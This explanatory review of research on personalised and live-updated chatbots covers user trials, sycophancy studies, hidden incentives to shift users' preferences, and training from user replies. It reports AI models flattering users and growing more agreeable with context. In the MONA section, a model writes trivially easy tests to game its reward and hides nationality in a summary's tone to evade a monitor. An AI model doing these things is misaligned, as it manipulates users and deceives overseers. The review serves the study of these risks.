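| Self-reported depth of disclosure | +0.12 | +0.04 | −0.01 |
| Usefulness of the chatbot | +0.12 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
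| Willingness to take its advice | +0.08 | +0.02 | +0.05 |

All four control trends are statistically significant. The only significant extra change is the last one in the survey column, and it is barely significant (p = 0.046). Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure drove several of the changes more than personalisation did.

The comparison between arms is stronger evidence than the trends over time. Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show how people's answers would have changed over five days without one. The topics may also have contributed to the trends. If everyone took them in the listed order, people described an ideal relationship on the first day and an old hurt on the fourth, which could have led them to disclose more deeply whatever the chatbot did.

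Memory did seem to affect how much people disclosed. The number of personal details in their messages rose faster with the memory chatbot than with the control (d = 0.08 per session), although they didn't report more intimate conversations. Over the week, the count averaged 3.34 with the memory chatbot and 3.04 with the control, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction.

To measure over-reliance, the researchers ended the trial with a task in which people gave alternative uses for a household object. An AI offered suggestions, some impossible, and people believed that their bonus depended partly on giving plausible answers. People in the personalised arms accepted about as many impossible suggestions as those in the control arm (d = 0.05 for memory and 0.07 for survey). People in the memory arm accepted more of the plausible ones (d = 0.17), but taking good suggestions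 is not over-reliance. People did the task only once, so we can't tell from it whether the week had made them more reliant.

Personalisation didn't make people more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice either (d = −0.08 and −0.07). Comfort with asking acquaintances, friends and experts fell over the five days in the control and memory arms, but in the survey arm comfort with friends and experts held steady. After the trial, people in the control arm were 0.66 points less comfortable asking experts than chatbots, and this gap was 0.30 points smaller in the survey arm. The gap for friends was 0.25 points smaller, but this difference was not significant after correction. Akbulut and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a chatbot working from a questionnaire feels more like a machine and so less like a substitute for a friend.

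On the first day, participants in both personalised arms were less willing than the control group to take the chatbot's advice (d = −0.35 for memory and −0.41 for survey). Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions to personalise, which were the same in both chatbots' prompts, may explain the difference. It probably isn't an effect of personalisation itself, such as resentment of a chatbot that already seems to know the user, because the memory chatbot had nothing to remember yet.

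### Four weeks with a warmer chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that varied the chatbot's behaviour as well as its memory, so it bears more directly on what training could reward. The researchers used a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the signals inside a language model. Adding the vector made the chatbot behave more like a friend, with jokes, simulated feelings and claims of personal experience, while subtracting it made the chatbot cold and formal. They recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either their own emotional lives or government policy, and to use a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations.

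In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. Sadness that the week's conversations were over, a sign of attachment, grew in every group and grew faster with the warm versions, though most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Averaged over the month, this sadness was 6.0 points higher among people with warm versions.

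The warm versions also raised reliance by 2.7 points, willingness to disclose by 2.5, and the intention to seek AI companionship by 5.8. They did not improve people's emotional or social health. The topic affected reliance more than warmth did. People who discussed their emotional lives scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who discussed policy.

Memory again had little effect. People saw a chatbot with memory as slightly more of a friend (3.0 points), but memory had no detectable effect on how engaging or likeable they found it, or on their health. Warmth may partly replace memory, since even among people whose chatbot had no memory, the warm versions seemed 13.2 points more personalised than the cold ones.

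A pooled model could therefore have many of these effects without any information about its users. The average participant liked warmth, so training a pooled model on participants' ratings would reward warmth toward everyone. A short credit horizon would not remove this incentive, because warmth had its largest advantage in the first session. Ana's flattery, by contrast, lowered approval in that session (0.55 against 0.60).

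The trial also suggests that the choice of training signal matters. Kirk and colleagues compared how each person's liking for the chatbot and sadness at parting from it changed over time. For 23% of people, liking fell while sadness rose, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations were also emotional. Training on ratings would pick up these people's falling approval, while training on return visits might reward the same change. The trial fixed the number of sessions, so it could not measure how often people would have come back.

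In a separate trial, Kirk and colleagues gave 1,506 people a single session and surveyed them again a month later. Warmth then had no detectable effect on their intention to seek AI companionship. This fits the idea that the change needs repeated exposure, but the researchers did not assign people to the two trials at random. Trends from the first few days also may not continue. Closeness rose over DeepMind's five days, but in Kirk and colleagues' longer trial, the feeling of being connected to the chatbot and understood by it fell by 1.7 points a week.

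### Weights trained on people's own ratings

Both trials personalised the chatbot through its prompt. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Leqi and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting a model with fine-tuning its weights. The training data came from PRISM, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated answers from language models in 2023. In 2025, 530 of them returned to test the resulting models without knowing which was which. The fine-tuning therefore used their own two-year-old ratings as well as the other participants' ratings.

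Each person talked to four versions of a small Llama model. The base version had no further training. The prompted version received the person's demographic details, sometimes with a summary of their preferences, and for some people it ran on a larger Llama model. The pooled version had one set of weights trained on everyone's ratings to make preferred answers more likely.

The personalised version used partial pooling. Everyone's ratings trained its main weights, but it also placed ten learned vectors before each user's prompt. For user i, these vectors are

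eᵢ = V wᵢ,

where V is a bank of components shared by all users and wᵢ is the user's own set of mixing weights. Training minimised

α × (loss with the user's own vectors) + (1 − α) × (loss with a generic set of vectors),

where α sets how much the individual fit counts. The generic set lets the model serve people whose ratings it has never seen.

| Version | Chosen as best first answer | Rating after the conversation, compared with base (0–100 scale) |
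|---|---|---|
| Personalised weights | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled weights | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Base | 22.0% | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the benefit came from training on ratings, even when they were pooled. Fitting the weights to each person added about 1.5 points, a quarter of the total gain, and when people ranked the four versions after talking to them, the difference between personalised and pooled weights was not significant. The poor result for prompting is weak evidence about leading products, because Kirk and colleagues used fairly small models and did not optimise the prompts. The prompted versions also gave shorter answers, and people tended to choose longer ones.

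*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger benefit. Each of 28 volunteers chose the better answer in 15 pairs, and the researchers used those choices to learn that person's preferences. The volunteers then preferred the personalised answers to GPT-4o's 67% of the time. But GPT-4o is a general-purpose model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain a single model trained on all the volunteers' choices would have achieved.

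*PRISM-X* also shows that training on ratings can change more than how helpful a model is. On a 10-point scale, the fine-tuned versions scored 0.50 higher for sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) and 0.63 higher for relationship-seeking. People gave higher ratings to answers with more of either trait. With answer length and the other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.3 points higher. The increase was larger for specific, concrete answers, at 4.9 points. This analysis combines the two fine-tuned versions, so it doesn't show whether personalised weights produce more flattery than pooled ones.

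Participants' stated preferences seem to have changed little between 2023 and 2025, even though the share using language models daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3%. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants their own 2023 descriptions of a good assistant, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. This is some evidence against rapid changes in taste, although people may be inclined to endorse their own words. It isn't evidence about habits or reliance, which can change while stated preferences stay the same.

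### When the model changes instead

A model with fixed weights can also become more agreeable as it learns about someone. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, using conversations from 38 American college students who used a chatbot for two weeks. Each student sent 90 messages on average, producing a conversation of about 34,000 tokens.

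The researchers then gave five models ten requests for personal advice, adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it never suggested that the person had done something wrong. GPT-4o classified the answers, and its labels matched the majority view of three human judges 81.5% of the time.

Without context, between 30% and 73% of answers were sycophantic, depending on the model. Adding a short profile drawn from a student's conversations raised the rate by an estimated 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. The profile had no significant effect on Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1. Adding the full conversations instead raised the rate less for Gemini (12 points) but more for Llama (25 points).

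As a control, Jain and colleagues gave the models unrelated artificial conversations of the same length. Sycophancy still rose by 15 points for Llama and 9 for Gemini, so some of the increase had nothing to do with the student. A model's political explanations moved closer to a student's views when the model could infer those views accurately, but having the conversation in context was not enough by itself.

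These figures measure the models' behaviour. The study did not test whether the students' beliefs changed, though in MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain warns that someone who starts to outsource their thinking to a model may end up in an echo chamber. Stored notes could add to the problem in a live-updated model. If a profile makes answers more agreeable and people rate agreeable answers more highly, training on those ratings would strengthen the behaviour, though this is an inference from separate studies.

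### Training on reactions as they happen

None of these studies updated a model on its participants' reactions while they used it. *PRISM-X* came closest, but it fine-tuned its models on two-year-old ratings of other models' answers, so they could not learn from any change they caused.

Researchers can run the full cycle more easily with simulated users, including ones whose preferences change, but simulated users can respond quite differently from people. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each *PRISM-X* participant. Shown the same four conversations, GPT-4o picked the participant's favourite model 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When a real person became more sycophantic, the model they were talking to tended to become more sycophantic in its next reply, but with simulated users it tended to become less sycophantic.

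Like Google's advertising tests, these trials mostly report averages, which can hide large changes in a few susceptible people. Akbulut and colleagues planned their trial to detect average effects of d = 0.30 or more.

A more direct trial would randomly assign people to a frozen model, a pooled model or their own adapters, and update the last two on users' feedback for several months. Then treating all the groups identically and comparing them, as Google did, would show how much each scheme had changed its users.

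## Rotating learners among environments

The chatbot trials show that a model's behaviour can change people. Whether training rewards the model for doing so depends partly on the learning algorithm, and researchers have tested this with simple games and simulated users. Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues raised the problem in a 2019 workshop paper, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, noting that developers commonly train recommenders as if the recommenders had no influence on the world. In a 2020 paper, Krueger and colleagues built tests to find out which algorithms exploit such influence, and tried context swapping as a remedy.

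### A game against one's own last move

Their reinforcement-learning test adapts the prisoner's dilemma. In that game each of two players gains by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate. Here a single learner plays against its own previous move, and its rewards are:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last round** | −0.5 | −1 |
| **Cooperated last round** | 0.5 | 0 |

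Cooperating lowers the current round's reward by 0.5 and raises the next round's by 1. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. But the designers set the learner to count only the current reward, so it should defect. If it cooperates, it is giving up reward now to improve its position later, and it fails the test.

The dinner assistant faces the same game if it can flatter Ana every week. Suppose flattery lowers her approval by 0.05 that week and raises it by 0.10 the week after. Answering plainly every week then earns 0.60 a week, and flattering her every week earns 0.65. A plain answer the week after flattery earns 0.70, and flattery the week after a plain answer earns 0.55. These are the four rewards in the table divided by ten, with 0.65 added. Flattering Ana corresponds to "cooperating" in the game.

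Let p be the chance that the learner cooperates now and q the chance that it cooperated last round. Its average reward is

q − 0.5p − 0.5.

If q stays fixed, the reward falls as p rises, so the learner should defect. But if the learner keeps the same policy, q soon equals p and the reward becomes 0.5p − 0.5, which rises with p. The outcome depends on whether training gives the learner credit for changing q.

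Krueger and colleagues first used REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, with no weight on future rewards. It learned to defect and so passed.

In their other test, a learner forecasts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best forecast for each is zero. But if it forecasts more than 0.5 for one, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes trivial to predict. The bad forecast adds more than 0.25 to the expected squared error now, in exchange for a smaller error later. This resembles a model that suggests pasta to make Ana's dinners more regular. Ordinary gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, passed this test too.

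### How a short-sighted learner comes to cooperate

The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training. This outer loop trains many learners side by side. After a set number of steps, called the interval, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. It therefore selects weights as well as settings.

The experiments used populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners in the game. With large populations and short intervals between rounds of selection, the learners often cooperated, although each learner's own training still gave no weight to future rewards. A large population is more likely to contain an unusually successful cooperator, and short intervals create more chances for selection to copy it. Learners also often failed the prediction test under population-based training.

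Krueger and colleagues propose two causes. One is that the outer loop works on a longer time-scale. It scores a learner only after several rounds, by which time the learner's reward depends on the state its earlier moves created. To isolate this cause, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximise total reward over an interval. The learners then cooperated only when the interval was longer than one round.

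However, population-based training produced cooperation even with an interval of one, which a longer time-scale can't explain. The other proposed cause is a correlation between the learner's current policy and its current state. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated last round, so it is probably in the higher-reward row of the table. Selecting on a single round's reward can therefore favour learners that cooperate habitually.

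Krueger and colleagues isolated this cause with Q-learning, which estimates each action's reward and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. They gave future rewards no weight and used no outer loop. If both previous moves were equally common, the estimates would be the averages of the table's columns, 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating. But the learner chooses at random only 10% of the time and otherwise repeats its preferred action, so its records are mostly of defecting after defecting, which earns −0.5, and cooperating after cooperating, which earns 0. Cooperating therefore has the higher average reward in these records, although defecting would have earned 0.5 more after either previous move.

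In three of five runs, cooperation stayed at around 80–90% and the estimates for the two actions remained almost equal. The reward table probably explains this. An occasional defection after cooperation earns 0.5, which makes defecting look attractive, but if the learner switches to defecting, each further defection earns −0.5 until cooperating looks better again.

To produce this failure, Krueger and colleagues had to set the initial state to cooperation and give the learner an artificial memory of having defected and earned −0.5. Without such a start, Q-learning always learned to defect, and even with it, only 10 of 30 runs ended in cooperation. The experiment shows that a one-round horizon does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it does not measure how often a deployed model would fail.

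A developer could make the same mistake by comparing Ana's average approval after flattery and after plain answers. If the assistant has spent some months flattering her and others answering plainly, her approval averages about 0.65 after flattery and about 0.60 after plain answers. Yet in any given week, a plain answer would have received 0.05 more approval than flattery. The developer can see this only by comparing answers given while Ana was in the same state.

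### Passing the benefit to another learner

Context swapping uses several learners and an equal number of copies of the environment. It works as follows:

1. Each learner acts once in its own copy.
2. It moves to the next copy, leaving the old one in whatever state its action produced.
3. The learner that arrives in the old copy acts there and collects the reward that this state makes possible.
4. The outer loop compares the learners' scores before any of them returns to a copy it has already visited. This requires more learners than steps in the interval.

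A cooperator now loses 0.5, and the benefit of 1 goes to whichever learner comes next. Population-based training ranks learners against one another, so helping the next learner lowers the cooperator's own rank.

To see the effect, suppose five learners all cooperate and earn 0 until one starts to defect. After every round, selection replaces the worst learner with a copy of the best, and the learners don't learn in any other way. Krueger and colleagues work through the first two rounds without rotation, and the remaining figures follow from the same rules.

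| Round | Defectors without rotation | Defectors with rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 0 | 4 |
| 7 | 0 | 5 |

Without rotation, a defector earns 0.5 once and then −0.5 in every later round, because it stays in the state it created. Cooperators keep earning 0, so selection eventually removes the defectors. With rotation, a defector can move to a copy of the environment that another learner left in a good state. The cooperator that takes over the defector's old copy earns −1, and selection replaces it with another defector.

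Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of the plain learners in both tests. It also kept every Q-learner from settling into cooperation, except with 10 learners and an interval of one, where cooperation still occurred as much as 20% of the time.

Krueger and colleagues do not explain this exception in the paper or its appendices. That setup did have more learners than steps in the interval. One possible reason is that selection fills a small population with copies of the same learner, so the benefit of a learner's cooperation may go to a copy with the same weights. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation.

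### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicts which type of article a visitor will click and puts one type at the top of the page. The visitor's interest in that type then rises by a fixed amount, and the simulation rescales all their interests so that one can grow only if the others shrink. Their loyalty to the site also changes in proportion to their interest in the article, and more loyal types of user visit more often.

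The researchers ran 20 trials of 20 learners each, with and without population-based training, which selected on accuracy every ten steps. With population-based training, the learners became accurate sooner, users' interests drifted faster and further, and the mix of visitors changed faster. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically made up almost the whole audience.

An accurate recommender shows people their favourite topics more often, which changes them more even if nothing rewards the change, so these results alone do not show that selection rewarded the drift. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared the two methods at equal accuracy. Population-based training changed users less than ordinary training did below about 60% accuracy, and more above it. They suggest that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. The 60% threshold is specific to this simulation,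 and the general pattern held only when loyalty changed faster than interests.

Context swapping had no significant effect here on how fast or how far users changed under population-based training, and without that outer loop it mainly hampered learning. Krueger and colleagues explain in an appendix that all copies of the site start with the same users, but the audiences drift apart, so the best recommendation in one copy may be wrong in another. In the game, by contrast, defecting always earned more in the current round.

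Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, repeated the news simulation with 100 random seeds and got a worse result for context swapping. Swapping slowed learning at first, so preferences drifted less. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and by the end preferences had drifted further than without swapping.

Rotating learners among copies of an environment has two weaknesses. A learner eventually returns to each copy, so rotation weakens the incentive to change users but doesn't remove it. The copies also diverge, so a learner moves to an audience whose history differs from that of the audience it just served.

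### Scoring a model as if its users had not changed

Farquhar and colleagues instead tried to remove the incentive from the score itself. A path-specific objective credits an action only with effects that reach the reward by permitted routes. Suppose suggesting pasta tonight makes Ana accept more pasta next month. A path-specific score uses an estimate of the tastes she would have had without that suggestion, so the assistant gains nothing from changing them.

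They estimated those tastes in three ways: by freezing users' initial preferences, by simulating how preferences would develop under random recommendations, and by assuming a simple rule for how people's favourite topics grow. All three methods reduced drift without meaningfully harming accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. The researchers still let the recommender gain from users' loyalty because they considered it fine to earn loyalty through good service.

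A model trained this way can still respond to changes it did not seek. In another experiment, an agent can reach an ice cream quickly by pushing a person off a path and into a river. The agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way round, but uses the short path if the person has already fallen in. Similarly, if Ana came to love pasta on holiday, the assistant could suggest more of it.

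The method is much easier to use in a simulation than with real users. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments generally can't identify these effects beyond a single step, so a developer would need further assumptions about how Ana's tastes would have developed. Somebody must also decide which changes may count towards the score.

Removing the incentive does not remove the drift either. Preferences moved even when the simulated site recommended articles at random, because showing any topic increased interest in it. Carroll and colleagues measure influence against what would have happened if the system had done nothing. Under their definition, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best for it has such an effect. Any objective would therefore create that incentive on this site, since every recommendation changes somebody's interests. Path-specific objectives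 rely on a narrower definition, which covers only changes that help to raise the score.

Freezing a model of users' preferences also works only if the model stays independent of the recommender's influence. *Discovering Agents* (2022) examines a recommender that is scored on the clicks a user model predicts instead of real clicks. If the developer built that user model from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would also change the predictions. The recommender would then adapt to its own influence on people and could again be steering them. A live-updated assistant would run this risk if its developer refitted the user model in every cycle.

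### Short horizons in language models

The learners in these tests were tiny, and the policy in the game was a single number. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested short credit horizons on Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash in two-step tasks. In one task, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned one reward for correct tests and another if the program passed them. When training credited the tests with the later reward, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests. When each step earned only its own reward, the model did not learn to do this, and its programs did better on tests it had not seen.

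In the other task, the model summarised a loan application and then decided on the loan from its summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality determined the right answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. With the longer horizon, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, while with the shorter one its decisions did not depend on nationality.

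This is encouraging for live updates that credit each answer only with the immediate reaction to it. But Farquhar and colleagues state that their method cannot prevent sycophancy when an agreeable answer is rewarded immediately. The same applies to warmth, which was rewarded from the first session in the four-week trial.

The other limit is on how the developer judges each step. In *MONA*, an overseer can reward a step because it seems likely to be useful later, but the reward must not depend on what actually happens later. When the researchers instead scored each summary by the decision that a frozen model made from it, nationality reappeared in the summaries. Live updates could easily repeat this error. If a developer scores tonight's dinner suggestion by Ana's approval next week, the update rewards the assistant for changing her, even though it uses only one score.

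### Why pooling is not rotation

None of these experiments tested pooled or per-user updating of a language model, so what they imply for the two schemes is an inference.

Context swapping works because when one learner changes Ana, another learner, with different weights and a separate score, gets the benefit. A pooled model also moves between users, from Ana to Tom to thousands of others, but it serves Ana again the following week with the same shared weights, apart from any updates in between. The model can therefore benefit from changing her, or any other user who stays.

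If four assistants took turns with Ana in the original dinner example, the one that flattered her would lose 0.05 and the other three would gain 0.10 each. A pooled model incurs the loss and gets all three gains, and so does Ana's own adapter, because it always stays with her.

Both schemes therefore leave the incentive to change the user in place. Jain's formula for Cursor Tab should keep that incentive hidden, as REINFORCE does in the game, but a long A/B test that keeps each user on one version could reveal it for a pooled model.

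With per-user weights, an outer loop would usually compare learners that have each stayed with one person. If a developer picked the most successful adapters after three months as starting points for new users, some of them would have succeeded by serving their original users well, and others by making those users easier to please.

A developer could try real context swapping by keeping several pooled models and moving users among them. With four models and weekly sessions, Ana would return to the same model every four weeks, so the developer would have to compare the models at least every three weeks. The models would need to learn separately. If they shared updates and one model flattered Ana, the next model she used would already have the same habit, and she would already be more approving. And if the models' groups of users became too different, the models could fail in the same way as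 the recommenders on the news site.

For per-user updating, the developer could instead give Ana several adapters and alternate them. Each would train on her own replies, so none would have to adapt to a stranger. But with four adapters, each would learn from only seven or eight of her thirty dinners a month.

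## Separate weights for each user, learned from that user's replies

Researchers have trained separate weights for individual users in two main ways. The older way fits an adapter to records of what a person has already done. The newer way changes the weights after the person replies to the model, so the model can learn from reactions to its own answers, which the older way doesn't allow. The newer way is a live update if the person is real.

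### Adapters fitted to a user's history

Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, gave each user a private LoRA adapter. They called the method OPPU, for "One PEFT Per User"; PEFT, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, covers methods such as LoRA that train only a small fraction of a model's weights. They first trained Llama-2-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, on many people's examples of a task, such as choosing a tag for a film. They then froze this model and trained a rank-8 adapter for each of 100 other people, those with the longest histories, to reproduce that person's past choices. Each adapter had about 4.2 million weights and covered two matrices in each of the model's 32 layers.

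On film tags, the adapter raised accuracy from 47.8% to 60.0%. Retrieving the four most relevant records from the person's history and adding them to the prompt instead reached 62.2%, and combining the two methods reached 64.5%. The adapter seemed more useful when the history contained nothing similar to the current question. In a test of which paper a researcher would cite, Tan and colleagues kept only the 100 least relevant records in each history. Accuracy with retrieval fell from 65.9% to 62.6%, while the adapter stayed at 68.3%. The test had only 123 questions, so the drop with retrieval amounts to four answers.

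OPPU does not reward the model for changing its user. The records are older than the adapter, so the adapter's outputs cannot affect its training data. That would change if a developer refitted the adapter every month, because the newer records would include tags the user had accepted from it.

Adapters trained separately on different people's data also have much in common. Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?*, trained OPPU adapters independently and looked for patterns in how they changed the model. Just 32 directions, learned from some users' adapters, accounted for 54% to 68% of the changes in other users' adapters (measured by squared size), compared with less than 1% for random directions. Much of what each adapter stores could therefore be shared, which helps explain the interest in having a common network produce the adapters.

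### Using the next message as a correction

OPPU needs records that pair a question with the right answer. Ordinary conversations rarely contain such pairs, because people who dislike an answer usually complain about it rather than write a better one. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to train on the complaint itself. A language model can often correct its answer when the complaint is in its prompt, and the method trains the model to give that corrected answer before anyone complains.

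They call it self-distillation policy optimisation. Distillation trains one model to imitate another, and in self-distillation the model imitates itself with extra information in the prompt. The method has five steps:

1. The model answers the user, and the software records the probability it gave to each token of the answer.
2. The user sends another message.
3. The software adds that message to the original prompt, with a note that it comes from the future and should guide the answer. It then recomputes the probability of each token in the original answer. The model doesn't have to write a new one.
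4. For each token, the software takes the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one.
5. The update makes tokens with a positive log-ratio more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely, for the original prompt without the extra message.

In symbols, let x be the conversation so far, y the answer and o the user's next message. The log-ratio for the i-th token is

Aᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)],

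where π is the model's probability. In reinforcement learning, a number that tells training how strongly to encourage or discourage an action is called an advantage, and Aᵢ has that role here. It gives every token its own number, whereas a thumbs-up gives one number to the whole answer.

Kleine Buening and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks, "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The model answers, "YES, water is wet." The user replies, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are invented to show the calculation, which uses natural logarithms.

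| Token in the answer | Probability without the complaint | Probability with the complaint | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.80 | 0.84 | +0.05 |
| , (comma) | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.22 |

The update barely changes the probability of "YES" but makes the comma much less likely, so the model is more likely to stop after one word. "Water" gets a smaller penalty because its probability is calculated as if the comma were already there. As the model learns to stop after "YES", its probabilities with and without the complaint converge, so the log-ratios and the updates from that complaint shrink toward zero.

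The log-ratios in real examples mostly looked sensible. When a user asked for a more formal version of an email, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" had large negative values. When a user followed an email request with "What is 27*4?", the values were close to zero throughout.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also argue mathematically that the method increases the user's satisfaction, though they stress that the argument's assumptions are idealised. One assumption is that the model treats the user's next message as Bayesian evidence about which answer came before it. This fits the YES or NO example badly, because people complain about wordiness mostly after wordy answers, and a Bayesian who saw only the complaint would think a wordy answer *more* likely. The method works because the prompt presents the complaint as guidance, so the experiments are better evidence for it than the argument is.

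### Results with simulated users

Kleine Buening and colleagues tested whether the method can personalise a model by training Qwen3-4B, an open model with about 4 billion weights, on the replies of one simulated user at a time. The model wrote summaries, and the larger Qwen3-8B simulated a user who wanted concise, casual and beginner-friendly text. For each of 256 prompts kept out of training, Qwen3-8B also judged whether the trained model's answer or the original model's suited the user better.

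The trained model won more than 85% of these comparisons after 50 interactions and more than 95% after 200. Each update used 16 interactions, so the first 50 provided enough for about three updates. If Ana replied to her assistant once a day, she would provide 50 interactions in under two months. The trained model did as well as, and sometimes better than, an untrained copy with the user's preferences written in its prompt.

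In another run, the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 interactions, so the user now wanted detailed, professional text. The model soon unlearned its earlier style and adopted the new one. An adapter trained this way could quickly follow a change in Ana's tastes, and it would do so just as quickly whether she changed for her own reasons or because of the assistant.

In a third experiment, Qwen3-8B learned three preferences in sequence, with 500 interactions for each: no emojis, no filler praise such as "Good question", and short answers with little formatting. The model kept the earlier preferences as it learned the later ones, but the three were compatible, so this doesn't show what happens when a person wants different things in different situations. Claude Haiku 4.5 played the user and the judge here because smaller models had been too unreliable.

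Hwang, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization*, repeated the approach with newer models and eight simulated users, each with a separate model. Models trained with the original method beat their untrained versions in 84.5% to 89.0% of comparisons, averaged over 250 interactions, but some got worse again in later interactions. Hwang and colleagues reduced this problem by having the model keep a written list of guesses about the user, each with a confidence score from 1 to 5, and revise it as evidence came in. With this list and a running summary in the prompt, the win rates were 88.2% to 92.1%.

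These results show that a few dozen replies can change a model's style, at least when every reply is about style. The researchers told the simulated users to judge each answer only by their assigned preferences, whereas Ana would often just ask her next question. The judges in Kleine Buening and colleagues' experiments also ignored whether answers were correct, so a model could win with short, casual answers that were wrong.

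### The same method with pooled weights

The method doesn't require the replies to come from one person. Kleine Buening and colleagues also used it to train a single set of weights on 14,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real people's conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Another research group had selected these conversations because they contained feedback, such as complaints or requests for a revision. The conversations provided about 50,000 user replies.

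The researchers trained four models in this way and tested each before and after training. In the table, a language model judges the answers for AlpacaEval and the two ArenaHard columns. IFEval checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard, maths and coding | ArenaHard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
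|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Most of the changes are small improvements. The largest is Qwen3-4B's gain of 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, but the same model lost 1.2 points on maths and coding. Copying the stored answers does not explain the gains, because training Qwen3-4B to imitate those answers directly lowered its AlpacaEval score to 18.9. The choice of conversations also mattered. With 14,000 conversations picked at random from WildChat, Qwen3-8B gained only 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and lost 0.6 on maths and coding.

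These results do not show that separate weights work better than pooled ones, because the single-user tests measured how well a model fitted one person's style, while the pooled tests measured general ability. The pooled training was also not live. People had written their replies to other models months or years earlier, so the trained model could not have influenced them.

Kleine Buening and colleagues do not say whether they trained whole models or adapters, and their list of settings gives no adapter rank. Hwang and colleagues built on their code and trained adapters, so the method works with weights small enough for a developer to store separately for each user.

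| Experiment | Whose data | Weights trained | Did users react to the model in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | 100 people, separately | Rank-8 adapter for each person | No, stored histories |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues, single user | One simulated user at a time | Not stated | Yes, but the users were simulated |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues, pooled | Real users in 14,000 conversations | Not stated; one set for everyone | No, stored conversations |
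| Hwang and colleagues, single user | Eight simulated users, separately | Rank-32 adapter for each user | Yes, but the users were simulated |
| Hwang and colleagues, pooled | 300 users in a question-answering dataset | One rank-32 adapter for everyone | No, stored examples |

The pooled experiment by Hwang and colleagues shows that a model can personalise its answers without separate weights for each user. The model learned to use information about each user that was included in its prompt. Models trained with the original self-distillation method beat the untrained models in 57% to 70% of comparisons for the 300 users in the training data and in 57% to 72% for 250 new users, so they had learned a general skill of fitting answers to a person.

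### What learning from replies rewards

In the flattery example, training added up Ana's thumbs-ups, so anything that earned more of them raised the score. Self-distillation compares the model's probabilities with and without her next message, rather than adding up a score. The size of the difference depends on what she writes.

Suppose the assistant gives pasta a 50% chance and suggests it. These are invented figures for four ways Ana might react:

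| Ana's reaction | Chance of pasta with her message in the prompt | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| "Not pasta again" | 0.05 | −2.30 |
| "Fine" | 0.55 | +0.10 |
| She asks about something else | 0.50 | 0 |
| She closes the app | Not calculated | No update |

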